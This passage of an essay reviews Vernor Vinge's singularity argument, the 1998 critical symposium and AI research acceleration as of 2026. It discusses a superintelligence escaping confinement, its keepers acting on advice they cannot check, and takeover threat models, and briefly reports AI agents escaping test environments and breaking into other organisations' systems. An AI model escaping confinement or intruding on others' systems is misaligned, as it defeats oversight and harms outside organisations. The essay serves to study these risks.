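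This makes escape plausible but does not prove it would happen. A prisoner needs information as well as time, and the same ratio makes information arrive very slowly. If the keepers send one message a day, the prisoner waits about 2,700 years of its own time for each. It might never learn enough to work out how the lock operates or what its keepers are like.

The argument also requires the keepers to act on advice they cannot check. They could ask only for answers they can check, such as mathematical proofs, which a simple program can verify line by line. But this would give up much of the machine's usefulness, and rivals might not be so careful.

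Finally, Vinge's argument works only if the prisoner wants to leave. Readers assume this wish when Vinge asks them to imagine being locked up, but a machine that answers questions might not have it. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) observed that studies of superintelligence typically assume a mind that acts as a rational agent, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. If people could build very capable systems that are not agents of this kind, and keep them that way, the analogy would not apply to them.

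### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge's prisoner is only as clever as its keepers, but much faster. He called this "weak superhumanity", and guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million times its keepers' speed, three weeks would be more than 57,000 years of thinking. "Strong superhumanity" would be a better kind of mind, not just a faster one. He found it hard to describe precisely, so he asked whether a thousand years of dog life, with the dog's mind run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight.

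The panel had disagreed about whether speed is the same as intelligence. Moravec said that a machine like us but faster would be smarter, since it could take on problems too large for us to finish. Landis objected that discovering relativity would have been impressive even if it had taken Einstein fifty years. Krueger replied that Einstein had still discovered it faster than anybody else.

For many practical purposes, such as winning a war or dominating a market, Moravec is probably right that speed would be enough. A human-equivalent mind running a million times faster could do more than four centuries of work in an afternoon. But people could in time follow the work of a mind like their own, so Vinge's claim that the world after the singularity is unknowable depends on strong superhumanity. He believed that the best guesses about that world would come from thinking about the nature of strong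 superhumanity.

His evidence mostly concerns the weak kind. Better hardware can speed up a program that already equals a person, and the hardware trend is the best-documented part of the essay. The trend does not show that there is a level of mind as far above ours as ours is above a dog's, or how anyone would reach it. The comparison with dogs shows that differences in kind exist among animals, and Vinge extended the series above humans by analogy.

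### Built-in rules

The other way to make Drexler's proposal work was to put rules into the machine's mind, like the laws that forbid Isaac Asimov's fictional robots to harm people. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machine.

This is again an argument about incentives. It assumes that making a machine safe considerably reduces its ability and that whoever chooses the machine cares mainly about ability. But an owner may prefer a machine that reliably stays within its instructions to a cleverer one that might not, especially if the owner would be among the first to suffer. Vinge's argument is stronger where one party gets the benefit of the unrestricted machine and everyone shares the risk.

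He also argued that Good's ultraintelligent machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. But people would build the machine and might influence its goals, whereas rabbits had no such role in the making of people.

Vinge still found Asimov's dream wonderful. A willing slave with a thousand times your abilities could grant all your safe wishes and still have 99.9 percent of its time free. The universe would be full of benevolent gods, he wrote, "though one of *my* wishes might be to become one of them".

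### Intelligence amplification

Vinge thought people could not prevent the singularity but could influence how it began, much as a small push can start an avalanche. He hoped it would begin with intelligence amplification. He argued that this was very likely a much easier route than pure AI, because it would build on human minds, which already work, instead of requiring people to find out what minds are and then construct one from scratch. He claimed that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get the maximum score on any written intelligence test, though this may be better evidence that the tests are too easy than that the combination is superhuman.

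Vinge proposed several projects, including letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. Programs could already beat almost everyone, but few people had asked how a human might use that power to play better. Competition might help intelligence amplification as computer entries in tournaments had helped AI. He also wanted decision-support systems in which the user guides the program as much as the program informs the user.

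Of the projects on Vinge's list, the Internet was moving fastest, and he thought it might bring on the singularity before any of the others. He suspected that computer systems would already have collapsed under their own complexity without the advice administrators got from USENET, a worldwide collection of discussion groups.

Direct connections to the brain would be harder. Even 100 bits per second would be very useful to stroke victims who otherwise had to choose from menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but would require detailed knowledge of how vision works and an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes. Adding such a channel to the brain's existing ones, instead of replacing one, would be "vastly more intractable". Vinge suggested having the electrodes in place while the brain was still forming, and proposed experiments on animal embryos.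 The brain already works, but it wasn't designed to be extended, which rather weakens his claim that amplification is easier.

Vinge had hoped the discussion would yield "some clearly safer approaches to the Singularity", but concluded only that the proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Participants at a session with Vinge in Westlake had a milder version of this worry, that the Internet might divide society into those who used it and those who did not. Vinge and another participant answered that public access was growing, and mentioned the Cleveland Freenet.

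Public access would not address Vinge's deeper concern, which was human nature. People evolved to treat competition as deadly, and he thought a creature built from scratch might be much more benign than one with a core "based on fang and talon". It might be, but people also evolved affection and sympathy, and a machine built from scratch would start without them.

### From extinction to immortality

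Vinge wrote that the post-human era could be "pretty bad". The human race might die out. Or, as Drexler had remarked about nanotechnology, governments might decide that they no longer needed citizens. Vinge thought that extinction might not even be the scariest possibility. Superhuman minds would still have uses for components of roughly human intelligence, and might use some of them only to process signals. Other components might closely resemble people, but have a single-minded dedication that would put them in a mental hospital today. These components might be the closest things left to human beings.

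At the other extreme, people would become their own successors and live as long as they could make the universe last. Those who chose not to change would be treated kindly, and might even be allowed to think they were in charge. But Vinge thought that even in this case, a mind that never grew would be more like a tape loop than a person after a few thousand years. If it did grow, it might eventually feel little kinship with the person it had once been.

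Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at widely varying rates, some far higher than speech or writing allows. They could copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to fit a problem. He concluded that the new era would be "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame is based on separate, unchanging minds with only narrow channels between them. He thought some kind of ethics would still apply, and that the speed of the connection between two minds might determine whether they counted as one self or two. He also liked a "Meta-Golden Rule" that he remembered from Good, though he could not find where Good had published it. Under this rule, you treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Most of his friends didn't believe in it, since it is hard to say what the superior gets out of it.

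Some moral ideas depend on separate and lasting selves. If a person makes a promise and then divides into two, it isn't obvious who has to keep it, or whom to punish if nobody does. But pain doesn't obviously stop being bad because the mind that feels it can merge with another. Vinge's worst cases, extinction and minds reduced to signal processing, are also easy to judge by ordinary standards, as Vinge himself did. His conclusion is more plausible for a distant future of merging minds than for the years when there would still be people to harm.

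## The critics of 1998, Vinge's replies and the forecast in 2026

The economist Robin Hanson wrote in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it critically. In 1998 he tried to fix this by inviting 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the idea. Thirteen did, including the science-fiction writers Gregory Benford and David Brin, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Max More, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was still a teenager. Good, Minsky, Moravec and Drexler were invited but sent no comments. Vinge answered all thirteen. From 6 to 20 September, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology.

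Most people Vinge talked to doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one. Hanson's commenters mostly accepted that this would happen, and argued instead about how fast things would change afterwards and whether people could understand the result.

### How fast

Hanson thought that people who expected an intelligence explosion pictured an engineer that keeps redesigning itself to be 1 percent smarter, and assumed that each redesign would be as hard as the last.

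Suppose the first such gain takes a year. If the second requires the same amount of work, an engineer who is 1 percent more productive finishes it in 1/1.01 of a year, and the third takes 1/1.01² of a year. The time needed for infinitely many gains is

1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + … = 1/(1 − 1/1.01) = 101 years.

Intelligence grows slowly at first, taking about 50 years to double and 91 years to reach ten times its starting level. It passes a thousand times that level about five weeks before the end.

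If each gain is also 1 percent harder than the one before, the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra ability, so every gain takes a year. Intelligence then doubles about every 70 years and never explodes. If each gain is 2 percent harder, the first doubling takes about 100 years and the second about 200. The dispute depends on how much harder each gain is than the last, which nobody had measured.

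Hanson expected improvements to get harder, because people make the easiest ones first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and factory workers improve more slowly as they gain experience. Average IQ scores had risen for a century without accelerating. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades, but Moore's law had not sped up, because design tasks had also become harder. These examples show that diminishing returns are common, but they are weaker evidence about a mind that can redesign itself, because the people in them could not redesign their own minds.

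Yudkowsky had published a faster version of the same series, in which computers equal to humans take two years to double the speed of computers, then one year, then six months, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. Hanson replied that the number of people working on computer hardware had grown for half a century without a matching fall in the doubling time. Yudkowsky said he had meant the series as an illustration of positive feedback, not a technical argument.

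Vinge called very fast progress "a plausible side effect" of superhuman intelligence, and supported this mainly with his 1993 argument about the speed of simulation. Hanson took him to mean that progress speeds up as the processors involved get faster. He objected that progress had accelerated enormously over the previous hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster during the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of progress.

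Hal Finney, a programmer on the mailing list, suggested that the effect might appear only above a threshold, and that computers might still have been too weak, compared with all the human brains at work, to make much difference. This is a reasonable answer, but if nobody has reached the threshold, we can't use past progress to estimate how large the effect will be.

More had a different reason to expect slower change, which he called "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that a very fast mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and would need money and the cooperation of people and companies that work at their own pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work.

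Vinge did not answer More's argument in detail. But when Benford argued that superhuman minds would still depend on everyone else for their physical needs, Vinge replied that they would probably soon have their own infrastructure. That could eventually free them from the delays More described. Somebody would first have to build it in a world of factories and contracts, however, so More's argument is strongest for the early years, when people could still influence what happened.

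In a passage he added to *Technological Singularity* in 2003, Vinge described a hard takeoff as a transition to superhuman control that takes only a few hundred hours. A soft takeoff takes decades, perhaps more than a century, which leaves people time to plan and experiment. He told More that a soft takeoff would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one.

But he didn't expect one. On 15 September 1998 he told the mailing list that betting was really foolish, then ranked the possibilities. He thought the most likely was a very hard takeoff arising from large numbers of small connected computers. The second most likely was that there would be no singularity at all, because people would fail to manage the complexity of software. Intelligence amplification tied for third with a gentle merging of people and machines into a kind of global organism.

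Vinge's worst case was a hard takeoff during an arms race between two states, each believing that the first to build a superhuman mind would win for good. They would spy on each other with better and better technology, and the race would speed up until its last hours, when both sides would take great risks. Vinge thought this might cause human extinction. General Pederson in "Bookworm, Run!" had started such a race because he feared losing it, but he had time to think.

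### Whether people could understand it

Bostrom separated three claims that people made under the name "singularity". Verticality is the claim that progress will become extremely fast. Superintelligence is the claim that minds far better than ours will exist. Unpredictability is the claim that we know little about what the world will be like afterwards and cannot find out. One of these claims can be true while another is false. Superhuman minds might arrive slowly, or they might arrive quickly and behave as people had predicted.

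Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity. If nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody has a reason to bring it about in one way rather than another.

Bostrom also thought the claim was probably false. A superintelligence would have great power to make the world fit its values, so someone who knew those values could predict roughly what the world would become. The people who built the first one could influence its values. Bostrom expected it to keep its basic values and saw no reason why it should rebel and adopt some worthier purpose. It might be content to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, although he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one with that goal.

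This argument predicts the outcome more than the steps leading to it, much as a beginner can tell that the grandmaster will win without knowing the moves. Bostrom admitted that it might be hard to work out which arrangement of matter best serves a given value, or to imagine living in the result. To make the prediction, people must also know which values they have given the machine. Bostrom thought the machine would end up with unintended values only through "a serious mistake", but Minsky, writing about *True Names* fourteen years earlier, had thought the slightest accident could be enough.

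Hanson attacked Vinge's comparison with the goldfish. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they apparently cannot think abstractly at all, rather than because they are a certain distance below us on a scale of intelligence. Theories of language and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express and compute almost anything, and much more restricted ones. People are general systems, so Hanson saw little reason why someone could not explain new kinds of minds to them. He pointed out how much researchers had learned about quantum computers within a few years of taking them seriously. He saw the usual "fog of possibilities" ahead rather than a wall across the future.

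The objection refutes the goldfish comparison, but it doesn't prove that people could keep up. A person with enough paper can in principle carry out any computation that a computer can, but would die long before finishing most of them. Similarly, a person might be able to understand every page of an explanation but have no use for it because it would take ten thousand years to read.

Finney looked for a more modest kind of understanding. A butterfly has no idea what a human being is, but it avoids large animals, and this is enough to keep many butterflies alive. People might similarly predict a few things about superhuman minds, and these might be the things that mattered most to human safety.

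Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, though his intuition still favoured the strong version of unknowability. Over the previous five or ten years, he had come to find a more "level-headed" view plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person and depend on unconscious processes that coordinated vast amounts of information. Such a mind would seem to us like someone with extraordinarily good intuition.

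By then Vinge claimed only that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that such intelligence would produce kinds of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. In 1995 he had told *Wired* that things after the singularity were completely unknowable.

Hanson accepted the milder wording on 16 September, writing "O.K. Uncle", but thought that little specific remained. He had assumed that Vinge's concept and analysis were definite enough to focus a discussion. Now "singularity" seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds, and Vinge would not defend his dramatic opinions about how soon or how fast.

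The complaint is a little harsh. Vinge had defended his view of the speed, though only by analogy, and his second statement could still turn out to be false, if superhuman minds produced inventions that people could follow as easily as Mark Twain could have followed an account of the twenty-first century. But he gave no way to measure how understandable progress is, so almost any confusing decade could count in his favour.

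### What Bostrom and Yudkowsky took from Vinge

Bostrom kept Vinge's superhuman minds and the possibility of a very fast transition, but dropped the claim that the future beyond it was unpredictable. That left the practical question of which values the first superintelligence would have and who would choose them. He also rejected Vinge's suggestion that alien civilisations are silent because they have become too strange to deal with. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a large fraction of the speed of light, whatever its inner life was like.

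Yudkowsky took much more from Vinge. In his comment he wrote that when he read *True Names* he "learned how I would be spending the rest of my life". Vinge's range of dates matched Yudkowsky's own guess exactly, but Yudkowsky treated the date as something to work on. The slogan on his T-shirts was "Singularity 2005", which he called a target, not a prediction. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

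At the time he did not share Bostrom's interest in choosing the machine's values. He thought it dangerous to give an AI arbitrary goals, and expected a superintelligence to be better than people at discovering what is truly good, if anything is. He wrote that if he had to choose between humanity and the singularity, he would side with the latter. He later abandoned this position.

Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with Yudkowsky's comment and took that as a reason to be careful. He noticed that it presented the singularity as both good and inevitable, a combination that had driven many of the most successful ideologies whether or not their claims were true. Vinge had himself called the singularity unstoppable, but he had never been so sure that it was good.

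### Murphy's Counterpoint

Since nearly all the commenters expected machines to equal people eventually, Vinge made the opposite case himself. He asked readers to imagine that it is 2050, that this has not happened, and that they have to write an essay explaining why that was obvious all along. His own explanation was "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which holds that the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness.

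In symbols, E = k log H, where E is the effectiveness of the software, H that of the hardware and k a constant. Each doubling of H adds the same amount to E. If hardware improves a thousandfold twice, the second improvement adds no more to E than the first, although it requires a thousand times as much additional hardware. Exponential progress in chips would produce only linear progress in what computers can do.

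In this scenario, every attempt to build a very large system fails. The Y2K problem, which made many old programs misread the year 2000, would be just the first famous case. Vinge admitted that the law was "a bungle" as stated, because he hadn't said how to measure the effectiveness of software. But by 2003 he thought the difficulty of organising software was the strongest argument against the singularity.

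Vinge said he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if building large systems remained a matter of deterministic engineering. He would take it as a sign that the singularity was probably on its way if people began to get results from very powerful hardware by non-deterministic, biological methods. Ten or fifteen years later, the most powerful systems might best be described in animal terms. He thought people would accept such unpredictability even where lives were at stake, as they had long relied on animals, and gave Lassie as an example.

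Today's neural networks fit this description quite well. Engineers choose the data and write the training procedure, but they do not write the rules the network ends up following. Training adjusts billions of initially random numbers until the network performs well, and researchers then have to study the result to find out how it works. Vinge was somewhat early, since his fifteen years ended in 2013, when such networks had only begun to dominate fields like image recognition. But he picked the right kind of method when most software worked very differently.

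Murphy's Counterpoint may still be partly right. A language model's prediction error tends to fall by a fairly steady percentage each time its developers multiply the computing used to train it by ten, so each equal improvement takes much more computing than the last. Whether that amounts to Vinge's law depends on how much a small fall in error is worth, which he did not measure.

### The forecast in December 2026

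Vinge had said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and in 2003 he still thought the range reasonable. As of 2026, no machine surpasses people in every way that we call people smart or creative, so the singularity has not happened, but four years of his range remain.

Machines are already ahead of people in many particular ways. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called recent systems "smarter than people in many ways", and they have improved a great deal since. He also wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", and that it was less weird than it seemed it should be. He predicted that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. If this is a takeoff, it is a soft one, and Altman evidently thinks people can predict some of what lies beyond his event horizon.

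The best evidence on Good's feedback loop concerns Anthropic, another leading AI company. Staff of METR, an independent evaluator, worked there for eleven weeks in 2026, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. On the benchmark index behind the estimate, Anthropic's rate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

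METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If progress has doubled in speed, this would mean that without AI's help it would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. Even people who saw that evidence were unsure how to interpret it.

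A doubling might be the early part of an intelligence explosion, or it might be the one-time increase in research speed that Hanson would expect from a good new tool. The difference is whether the rate keeps rising as the models improve, which a single year of data cannot show.

The AI laboratory Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress in October 2026. But in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

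The two statements are easier to reconcile if "recursive self-improvement" means AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, as it does in that article. Good meant a machine better than people at designing machines. The laboratories describe something closer to Vinge's intelligence amplification, in which people and programs work together, and people may remain the slowest part of the process for some time.

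They may also be slow to notice when that changes. Vinge had imagined researchers surprised by what they had built. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for the automation of its research, and in August it judged the risks from its July models to be low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risks were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

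In at least one 2026 incident that METR investigated, AI agents also escaped test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Confinement can therefore fail even against machines well short of superhuman.

Some economists remain unimpressed. Quiggin (2026) wrote in *The Singularity has been postponed*, an essay built around a review he wrote in 2005, that superhuman AI is twenty years away, "like fusion power". He was joking about forecasts that always stay the same distance ahead. Vinge's forecast cannot keep moving in this way because he named calendar years.
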